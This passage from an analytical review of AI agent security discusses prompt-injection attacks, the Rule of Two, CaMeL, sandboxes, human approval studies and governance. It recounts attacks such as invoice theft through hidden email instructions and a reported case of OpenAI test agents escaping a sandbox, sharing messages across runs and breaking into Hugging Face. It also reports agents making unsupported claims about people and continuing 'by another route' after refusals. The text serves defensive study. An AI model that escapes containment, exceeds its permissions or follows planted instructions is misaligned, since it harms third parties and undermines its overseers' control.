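The agents in those teams shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users want different things from a shared resource. It used 77 scenarios in four settings to compare one coordinator acting for all users with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5. The scores measure different things in each setting, so they are comparable only within a row.

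| Shared resource | Coordinator | Separate agents | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value, which beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight |
| Queue of code changes before a release | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | A shared order of priority and an early decision to drop the last change: 97% |
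| Clinic calendar | 84% of urgent patients booked and displaced patients rebooked | 71% | Firm instructions to book the patient, and to act on information from relatives: 95% |
| Group food orders and bookings | Honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the team | | A block on checkout until the agent had read its messages |

The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. As groups grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. The block on checkout addressed this problem directly. When the failed Opus 5 runs were repeated, 73% succeeded with the block, compared with 46% with no change.

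More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message one another did better than those that could (81% vs. 70%). Messages can also carry errors. In 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs of the group orders, agents made claims about people that nothing they had read supported. Claude Opus 5 identified these claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones or show that the claims caused failures. If another agent saved such a claim, the memory would be wrong from the start, and later readers would have no sign that it was made up.

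The coordinator had advantages besides being a single agent. It had information about what every user wanted and could trade one request against another, while each member of the team acted for one person. But it didn't get the extra instructions that let the clinic team overtake it. People who work for rival companies are also unlikely to share a coordinator, however well it performs.

### Comparing agents with databases and offices

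Databases have always contained outdated, mistaken and forged records, and copies of an error can remain after the original is corrected. Office tasks have always gone undone because everyone assumed a colleague was doing them. The remedies that worked in these experiments are also familiar: overwriting old values, putting one person in charge, agreeing on priorities, and reading messages before paying. These similarities favour the view that agents repeat old problems faster.

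Three features could still make agents different. An agent can treat a sentence in its memory as an instruction, whereas software that reads an address from a database field treats it only as data. An agent also rewrites what it stores, so later copies may not match the original closely enough for anyone to find them. Agents on a team are often copies of one model and share the same blind spots, whereas colleagues in an office usually differ.

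An experiment could give the same false address to a conventional customer database and to an agent with memory, then let both handle a month of orders. Researchers would correct the original record, remove every copy that standard tracing tools could find, and count the orders that still went to the false address. If the two systems did equally well, ordinary record-keeping would be enough. If the agent kept using reworded copies, or kept following a habit formed from them, its memory would need controls that databases have not needed.

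Researchers could give the sepsis task to teams of human programmers and teams of agents, divide the work in the same way, and appoint a safety lead in half the teams of each kind. If human and agent teams had similar gaps and the lead closed them equally well, the cause would be the division of labour. Researchers should also test teams that mix models from different developers, since every team in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues ran on a single model. If mixed teams caught dangerous programs that uniform teams missed, even with the same roles and instructions, the danger would come from using copies of one model, a problem no human organisation has faced.

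## Whether established security controls can contain an agent

A poisoned memory or a misled teammate usually does damage only when an agent makes a tool call, and software outside the model can block that call. This is the basis for the view that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted program. The simplest control of this kind withholds some of the agent's abilities from the start instead of checking its calls.

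### Withholding one of three abilities

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to collect the data and send it out. Loading an image can be enough to send it, as in the attack on ChatGPT's memory. Companies fixed most of the attacks Willison had collected, usually by blocking the way the data got out. Users who combine tools from several suppliers don't get that protection, and Willison thinks their only safe course is to avoid giving an agent all three capabilities.

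Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it changes things or communicates externally. The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes deleting files and making payments as well as leaking data. An agent that requires all three needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

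Meta's main example is an email assistant, so the rule is easy to apply to the inbox agent.

| Property removed | What the agent can still do alone | What it can no longer do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted content | Read and answer mail from approved senders | Answer a new client who asks for a meeting |
| Private data | Read and answer strangers' mail from an account that holds nothing private | Check the user's calendar or search her old mail |
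| Changes and outside messages | Read everything, summarise it and draft replies | Archive newsletters, or write to anyone outside an approved list |

An agent needs all three properties to clear out newsletters and answer scheduling messages, so under the rule the user has to approve its actions. This makes the agent safer, but she loses much of what she wanted from it.

The rule applies to one session at a time, so it can miss an attack that spans several. In the invoice theft, the agent reads the stranger's email on Monday and sends the invoices on Thursday. Each session could satisfy the rule unless the developer counts a memory that came from a stranger's email as untrusted content. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may approve a request without reading it.

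### Sandboxes and checks on every tool call

Other controls let the agent keep its tools but limit how it uses them. A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. A policy gate is the kind of reference monitor described earlier, applied to tool calls. Agents need both because a valid login doesn't settle which actions an agent may take, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a hidden instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. A gate could catch this by checking the recipient, but it might miss a forbidden command written in an unfamiliar way, which a sandbox would block whatever the wording.

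In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how much each control contributes. Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. In Jing's system, a planner drafts each action, and a gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor runs only what the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the log. The 313 test cases included 117 workable attacks that disguised a forbidden command.

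| Controls | Disguised attacks that got through | Normal tasks permitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.3% | 100% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 100% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 100% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

When Jing merely told three commercial models to ask before doing anything dangerous, they let through 94.7% of such attacks. The scoring was strict, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming an agent might approve its own request. Jing scored the gate by the same rule, but on a larger set of cases.

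The full system refused 11.1% of normal tasks because the gate and the sandbox had different rules about which folders the agent could write to. Better configuration should prevent some of these refusals.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, 5 of 66 had an effect, a similar rate, but they were not the attacks the simulation had predicted. One of the five deleted a file outside the agent's permitted area. Testing also exposed four programming defects that design reviews had missed. One defect let an agent get approval for a file, replace its contents and run the replacement. These are familiar kinds of mistake, so they fit the view that agents bring old problems, but they also show that a system designed around a sound principle may not follow it in practice.

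### Planning before reading

A gate checks a tool call after the model has read untrusted text. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps that text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL combines a two-model arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023 with information-flow control, which labels data by source or sensitivity and enforces rules on where it may go.

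Suppose the user asks the inbox agent to send this week's invoices to the address in the latest email from accounts. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: find the latest email from accounts, extract the address, find the invoices, send them to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable that the planning model never reads.
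3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. Hidden text can trick it into returning the wrong address, but cannot add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. It labels the invoices in the same way.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy examines the tool, the values in the call and their labels. A policy that forbids sending invoices to an address taken from an untrusted email blocks the call.

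The white-text attack described earlier, which told the agent to forward a month of internal messages, fails at step 3 because the program contains no such action. The invoice theft reaches step 5, since a false address needs no extra action. The policy that stops it there would also block a genuine change of address unless the user confirmed it.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

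*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the 2024 test mentioned earlier, with comparable performance on tasks. Later tests also found it secure, but much less able to complete tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system completed 59, but a small share of attacks on it succeeded. The team behind that rival system ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

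*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports the finding and helps to explain it. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with each of two models when its policies were on, and roughly twice as many when they were off, which was about the same as the paper's own agent. Many of the tasks require untrusted data to influence an important action, which a strict policy forbids. The paper's agent allows exceptions called endorsements, in which a developer marks a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Endorsements allowed the agent to complete tasks that a strict policy would block, but they also let some attacks through.

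A control can also block every attack by stopping the agent from doing most of its work. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a filter that limits the agent to a few tools before it starts work. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks. With a gate that checked the values in each tool call, the agent completed 79.7% of tasks and 0.5% of attacks succeeded. With no defence, it completed 86.6% of tasks and 4.3% of attacks succeeded. The gate therefore reduced successful attacks from about 25 to three and lowered task completion by seven percentage points. The test used fixed attacks, most of which failed even with no defence, and the result may not hold against attackers who adapt.

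CaMeL's protection also depends on keeping its data labels at every step. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that make a model misread data. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL's two models without policies. Adding the policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%, because the implementation dropped the labels when the reading model extracted a value. A stricter mode, which also tracks indirect influence, reduced it to zero.

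Indirect influence matters because an attacker who can't add a step to the plan may still control which of the existing steps the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write instructions in advance for each thing the screen might show, and an attacker can make a malicious page look like whichever case suits them. With the larger models, these agents kept up to 57% of their normal performance.

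Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the agent's whole plan, written as a program, before it runs. A security team might require an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, or to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL's policies check one call at a time and can't naturally express the second rule. CaMeLoT maps the possible paths through the program and checks each one against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and revises the program before any tool runs. This is a promising defense against the attack chains Microsoft's red team built, in which no single step warranted review. It works only when the agent can write its plan in advance, so it suits routine office work better than open-ended research.

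### Hardening a whole platform

Most of those tests used a small set of simulated tools. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested three complete products, OpenClaw and its relatives NemoClaw and SeClaw. They ran 406 attacks on each product with five models. NemoClaw adds a separation between the software that runs the agent and the software that runs its tools. SeClaw has eight of the eleven defences the researchers looked for, including a sandbox, audits of add-ons and memory, and information-flow rules.

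With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw, but the improvement depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the overall success rate hardly changed (50.2% on OpenClaw and 49.8% on SeClaw), and instructions hidden in documents worked more often on SeClaw (71%, compared with 58%). With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was already 22% on OpenClaw and fell only to 21% on SeClaw. NemoClaw's separation lowered the average rate by less than two percentage points.

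Some of SeClaw's gain came from removing features. Malicious plugins, which run as ordinary code inside the agent's software, succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw because it doesn't load plugins that come bundled with other add-ons. This follows the principle of least privilege, but users lose the feature. Other defences achieved little. The memory audit lowered the success of the attacks it targeted by about one percentage point.

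Niu and colleagues also found that fixing one leak could cause another. SeClaw replaced free-form notifications with a form whose message field the model had to fill in. Some models that had left passwords out of their free-form notifications then put them in that field. A developer therefore has to test a defence together with the model it protects, which makes it less likely that the same software can be used safely with any model.

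### Turning a request into a policy

A gate can only enforce written rules. An agent's permissions depend on its user's request, so a person or program has to turn that request into rules.

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a user's words are correctly translated into a formal policy only if both permit and forbid the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this completely, because the words are ambiguous. "Clear out the newsletters" might become a rule that lets the agent archive any message with an unsubscribe link, including an airline's notice of a changed flight. A rule based on a list of known newsletters would leave the notice alone but miss every newsletter the user subscribed to last week. Existing systems often ask an LLM to do the translation and don't verify the result. Even Noyan's model, which was trained to choose permissions,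 often withheld ones that a task needed.

Software can catch some of the errors. CaMeLoT uses a model to extract rules from a request, then rejects any rule that is malformed or refers to a tool that doesn't exist. It has no comparable check for rules that the user wanted but the model left out. People leave things out too. The gate in *The Same Zero* checked fields called "recipient" and "to", but AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the gate didn't check where emails were being sent.

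Tests that report perfect enforcement usually start from a suitable policy. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumed that an attack had already fooled the model and inserted the malicious tool calls directly. None of those calls succeeded against its own system or against Progent, a rival system whose policies people had written by hand. This is strong evidence that ordinary software can enforce a good policy on a hijacked model, but it doesn't show how an agent would get such a policy for a task that nobody foresaw.

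### Labels that spread to everything

Information-flow control faces its own difficulty inside the model. In ordinary software, a programmer can follow a value from one variable to the next. An LLM reads its whole context at once, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a given sentence. The cautious rule is that an output y inherits every label on every input x:

L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

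Suppose the inbox agent has read the user's request (labelled "user"), her calendar ("private") and a stranger's email ("untrusted"). It writes "Tuesday at three works for me". The reply inherits all three labels, so a rule against sending private data to outsiders blocks it. The rule would also block "Thanks, got it", which reveals nothing from the calendar. The reply then becomes part of the context, and everything the agent writes afterwards carries all three labels too. Soon the labels no longer distinguish anything, a problem security researchers call label explosion or label creep. CaMeL avoids much of this by keeping data in separate variables that the planner never reads, but as a result it can't complete some tasks.

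*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests testing whether a source influenced the model's output by removing that source. If the software removes the calendar and the model still writes "Thanks, got it", the calendar probably didn't matter, and the reply could lose the "private" label. This test gives an estimate, not a guarantee. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measures how accurate such estimates can be, using a tool that reconstructs, after a run, which sources influenced which actions. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios built by the same team, the tool found 93.5% of the real influences, and 92.1% of those it reported were real. That is accurate enough to be useful in an investigation, but if a security control missed one flow in fifteen, an attacker could search for the flows it misses.

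*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the cautious labels but uses them with a checker, which compares each outgoing message with every protected record that might have influenced it and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Because it has the records, the checker can look for private facts that the agent has paraphrased, which a filter that reads only the message could miss.

A developer can also permit specific releases of sensitive data, which is called declassification. For example, the calendar tool could give the agent only the times when its user is free. A stranger could then learn that the user is busy on Thursday, but the agent couldn't reveal that she will be at a hospital, because it never had that information. This familiar method prevents the leak in the earlier hospital example because scheduling needs so little of the calendar. An agent that drafts a sensitive letter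 needs the details, so someone still has to decide which of them the recipient may see.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In these experiments, an attacker mostly tried to misuse an agent that had a limited set of tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox with no attacker involved. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two models, one of them an internal prototype, could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

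The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through a package service that many research jobs shared. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service from 8 July and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. They broke into parts of its infrastructure between 11 and 13 July, using login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

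Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The company did not yet know whose system it was. It had detected the intrusion with an LLM-based system that sorts security signals. It found no tampering with public models or datasets, fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the material, so they used an open-weight model instead. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion.

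Several protections failed together:

- **Network restrictions:** OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but the package service could contact the internet on an agent's behalf.
- **Separation between runs:** Agents in different sandboxes left one another messages through the service. OpenAI had given them a shared login, and they needed no flaw to do this.
- **Limits on access:** Agents used a login meant for fetching software as a first step towards administrator rights.
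- **Response to warnings:** An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Responders took the compromised service offline on 5 July and closed the flaws they had found, the tests resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

Impossible tasks added to the pressure. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer it let them work. Mythos 5 showed similar persistence in the UK test.

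### Failed containment or unfinished containment

Some people take this incident as a sign that containment will fail against capable models. Every large piece of software has undiscovered flaws. Defenders have to fix all of them, while an agent needs to find only one and can search without getting tired. The events of early July fit this reading well, since OpenAI repaired the service and its agents found a new flaw within days. OpenAI's first statement had called the test environment "highly isolated", so the company did not believe it had left the environment exposed.

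*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds that OpenAI's containment was incomplete. Established principles require a check on every route out, but the package service had none. They also call for a small trusted core, but the barrier depended on a large general-purpose product that every agent could write to. OpenAI largely agrees. It concluded that the fundamentals "remain as vital as ever" but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It has since moved high-risk work into stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls. It also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

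The reply is convincing about this incident but weaker as a general defence of containment, because after any escape somebody can name a principle that the builders broke. If "properly built" means only that nothing has escaped yet, no evidence could count against the claim. Even if properly built barriers work, OpenAI did not build this one properly despite its resources and strong reason for care, and most companies that deploy agents have less of both.

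To settle the question, builders would have to publish a policy and a list of every route out of the sandbox, and independent reviewers would have to confirm that the design meets the principles, before any agent runs. The testers would then assume that the model is hostile, as *Bounded Agents* does. They would give several generations of models the same time and computing power to escape from a sealed copy of the system surrounded by decoys. Some of the tasks would be impossible, because impossible tasks gave OpenAI's agents the strongest reason to look for a way out. Each model would face a minimal build with a few simple tools and a realistic one with the package services and browsers that useful work requires. The testers would also count completed tasks, so that a design could not pass by preventing agents from doing anything.

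If stronger models kept escaping from builds that reviewers had approved, and repairs didn't slow the escapes, the pessimists would be right. If escapes stopped once builders had removed shared services and closed the known routes, faulty construction would explain the incident. It is quite possible that the minimal build would hold and the realistic one would not. In that case, existing methods could contain an inbox agent that can only search, archive and send to approved addresses, but an agent that writes and runs its own code on a connected network would need a model that doesn't try to escape.

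## Who authorises, supervises and answers for an agent

A gate or sandbox enforces the permissions somebody chose, but it doesn't show whether that person was entitled to grant them. This question hardly arises with a chatbot, because a person who acts on its answer uses her own login and is subject to her employer's ordinary rules. Chatbot governance mostly concerns false, abusive or private text, and whether users know that a machine wrote it. When an agent acts, somebody has to establish whose authority it used, who could have stopped it and who answers for any damage.

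The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote, gives an example. A company lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad write access to its file systems. An employee outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

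The company's mistake was to check only what the agent may do. A safer rule permits an action only if it belongs to all three of the following sets:

P = U ∩ A ∩ T

Here U is what the person making the request is allowed to do, A is what the agent is allowed to do, and T is what the task needs. Deleting the logs is in A but not in U or T.

### One payment, four parties

Applying that rule gets harder when agents pass work to one another. Suppose the user asks her inbox agent to pay a £900 invoice. The inbox agent gives the job to her company's finance agent, which contacts an outside payment service's agent, which sends the money. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, describes this kind of chain in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). It warns that the last service may be able to identify only the agent that contacted it, not the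 person who started the chain.

The records are worst when people share credentials by giving an agent their own password, key or login session. The table compares this with giving each agent its own identity.

| Step | Record with the user's shared login | Record with separate identities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user asks the inbox agent to pay | User signed in | User authorised the inbox agent to pay this invoice |
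| The inbox agent passes on the job | Nothing new, or another sign-in by the user | Inbox agent, acting for the user, authorised the finance agent |
| The finance agent contacts the payment service | User requested a payment | Finance agent requested a payment, with the chain back to the user |
| The payment service sends the money | User paid £900 | Service paid £900 on that request |

If the money reaches a fraudster, an investigator can't tell whether the user made a mistake, the inbox agent followed a hidden instruction, or the finance agent misread the invoice. The shared-login record points to the user in all three cases.

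Members of the OpenID Foundation report that private equity firms have let AI assistants log in as partners while examining companies for mergers, and that insurers have let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The members give no counts, so these reports don't show how common the practice is. Sharing logins also makes stolen accounts harder to detect, because monitoring software is designed for logins that each belong to one person with fairly steady habits.

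### Separate identities and permissions that expire

The foundation's main recommendation is to give each agent its own identity, with a verifiable link to the person or organisation it acts for. Instead of the user's password, the agent would present a token, a digital pass that a service can check. OAuth, a standard for granting limited access, already includes a way to act on someone's behalf. For the payment above, a token could identify the finance agent and the user, permit one payment of £900 to one supplier, and expire within minutes.

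When an agent delegates, it should pass on no more authority than it holds:

Pₖ₊₁ ⊆ Pₖ

Here Pₖ is the set of permissions at step k of the chain. Without this limit, an agent could combine one agent's access to email with another's access to the company's accounts and end up with more power than any employee has.

Some companies use tokens that last four months, so a thief who copies one on its first day can use it for all that time unless someone revokes it. A five-minute token would give the thief at most five minutes. Short lifetimes also simplify revocation, because the company can stop issuing tokens and let the old ones expire. But short lifetimes do little against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can misuse a valid token immediately.

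Most of this extends existing practice, but some questions about delegation have no agreed answer. In its filing to NIST, Anthropic (2026) asks which permissions a second agent should inherit from the first, and whether the second should pass the first agent's credentials to a third. Anthropic also welcomes a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Wallsten and Oh Lam found agreement among the filings that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

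Even perfect identity records would not have exposed the invoice theft. They would show that the inbox agent, acting for its user with a valid token, sent the invoices to a new address. But a token records who passed on permission, not where information came from, so the records would not show that the address came from a stranger's email three days earlier. The six agencies describe a similar case, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did take those actions.

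Anthropic wants agents to identify themselves to websites, but it warns that developers will hide their agents if identification mainly makes them easier to block or charge. Anthropic sells browsing agents and so has an interest in cheap access, but its competitors would have the same incentive to hide their agents.

### What people catch when they approve actions

Companies often rely on human approval to confirm that an agent is using its authority as intended. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can fail even when the reviewer is attentive. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.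 The tool and the recipient are both approved, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them forbidden. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
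| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact call, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and there is weaker evidence that arranging it better also helps. After adjustment, the last group approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests than the group with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, each group approved 7 of 30 such requests.

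Forbidden requests are much rarer in ordinary work, so a better display would cause more wrong refusals for each forbidden action it stops. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are forbidden and the rates in the table still hold. With the short description, reviewers would approve between five and six of the forbidden requests and refuse about 82 legitimate ones, taking about four and a half hours at the median times. With the best display, they would approve between two and three, refuse about 140 legitimate ones and take about nine hours. Stopping three more forbidden actions would justify the extra time and nearly 60 more wrong refusals for large payments, but not for archiving newsletters.

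People also become less careful as approval requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in which one approval prompt, partway through each coding session, showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

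The auto-mode classifier described earlier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. This suggests that a tired reviewer adds very little to a good classifier. A reviewer who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better, but the study didn't test that.

These figures support a change that Anthropic had commercial reasons to make, since an agent that stops less often can do more work. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain some of the gap.

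Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Nearly all the commands may be safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan may be easier to judge than a command, or users may have more preferences about plans.

### Automatic approval and standing rules

Many users respond to frequent permission prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. It thinks that experienced users who turn on automatic approval are supervising differently. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. Both explanations could be true, for different users or for the same user at different times.

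*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

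Refusing an agent's request may also fail to enforce the limit the user intended, because it blocks one action when the user may have meant to forbid the result. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, after which the agent continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit.

Standing rules could in principle spare users these repeated decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time, a second relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information,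 deleting things, and reading private data.

People who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The result shows that letting people write their own rules won't protect them if the rules mostly postpone the decision. Yan compared whole designs, so the result doesn't explain why people who saw fewer prompts approved more overreach.

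### Deciding when to interrupt

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget, so a system that asks about 500 actions a day may be less safe than one that asks about five. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. The share of dangerous actions that a reviewer catches is

C = f × h

where f is the share of dangerous actions that reach her and h is the share of those that she refuses. If software asks about everything, f is 100%, and after 50 prompts h is about 5%, so she catches 5%. Suppose instead that it asks about only a few actions, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones. If she then refuses 17%, as the testers did early in their sessions, she catches about 15%. Asking less often would triple the number caught, although one dangerous action in ten would never reach her. But 85% would still go ahead, so neither arrangement is adequate without other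 controls.

Several coding products already automatically approve operations inside a sandbox and ask the user only when an operation would cross its boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and sandboxed Claude Code among them. This approach reduces approval requests and works well if the sandbox contains nothing valuable. But an inbox agent does most of its important work, such as sending email, outside any sandbox.

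In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Manual approval returns after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The six agencies say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Auto mode arguably meets this condition because the classifier is separate from the agent. But a manager can read a written rule requiring approval for payments above £500, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a classifier will stop.

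Approval also affects who gets the blame. A company that logs every click can show that an employee approved the action that caused the damage. But after 50 prompts, the testers missed about 19 out of 20 dangerous commands. A company that relies on such approvals has chosen a weak control and should answer for that choice, even if the employee also made a mistake.

### What the six agencies and NIST add to existing rules

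The agencies write that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. But they tell organisations to handle agent security within established cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats.

Most of their recommendations are established controls, including least privilege, separate environments, logging and tested plans for responding to incidents. A few are specific to agents. Organisations should:

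- prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and record each delegation with an expiry time
- standardise tool descriptions and remove persuasive language, since a model may choose a tool because its description is persuasive
- compare an agent's current goals with an approved version before it acts
- check whether an agent can evade its safeguards.

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. They also recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. The second recommendation makes sense for organisations that ignore the first, as many will. Approval by several agents may be weaker protection than it sounds, because Srinivasan and colleagues found that reviews by other agents didn't reliably make teams safer.

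NIST says responses to its consultation will inform voluntary guidelines on agent security. One of the most common requests was for an overlay, which adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. For example, the catalogue already includes least privilege, and an overlay for agents could require software to recalculate permissions for each task.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal force in practice. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. A company that ignored an overlay might therefore lose a lawsuit or its insurance cover without breaking any rule.

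### EU law has no category for agents

The EU's AI Act doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems, which it already defines to include systems with varying autonomy that can influence physical or virtual environments. The duties that apply to an agent under EU law depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

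Under the AI Act, a recruitment agent that screens CVs and drafts rejection emails is high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties for permitted systems. A program that only ranked the CVs would also be high-risk, because the classification depends on the use in recruitment, not on whether the system is an agent. A customer-service agent that issues refunds is mainly subject to transparency and data-protection duties, unless it also feeds into decisions such as those about credit or insurance. An agent that spends a company's money can therefore be subject to lighter duties under the Act than a program that only ranks CVs.

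The Act also divides responsibility among the model provider, the system provider that builds the inbox agent on the model, and the deployer that gives the agent to its staff. These may be three different companies, and each has its own duties. The system provider can't assume that the model provider's compliance covers the agent. Nannini and colleagues also argue that limits on privileges have to be enforced outside the model, as they are in the previous section's designs.

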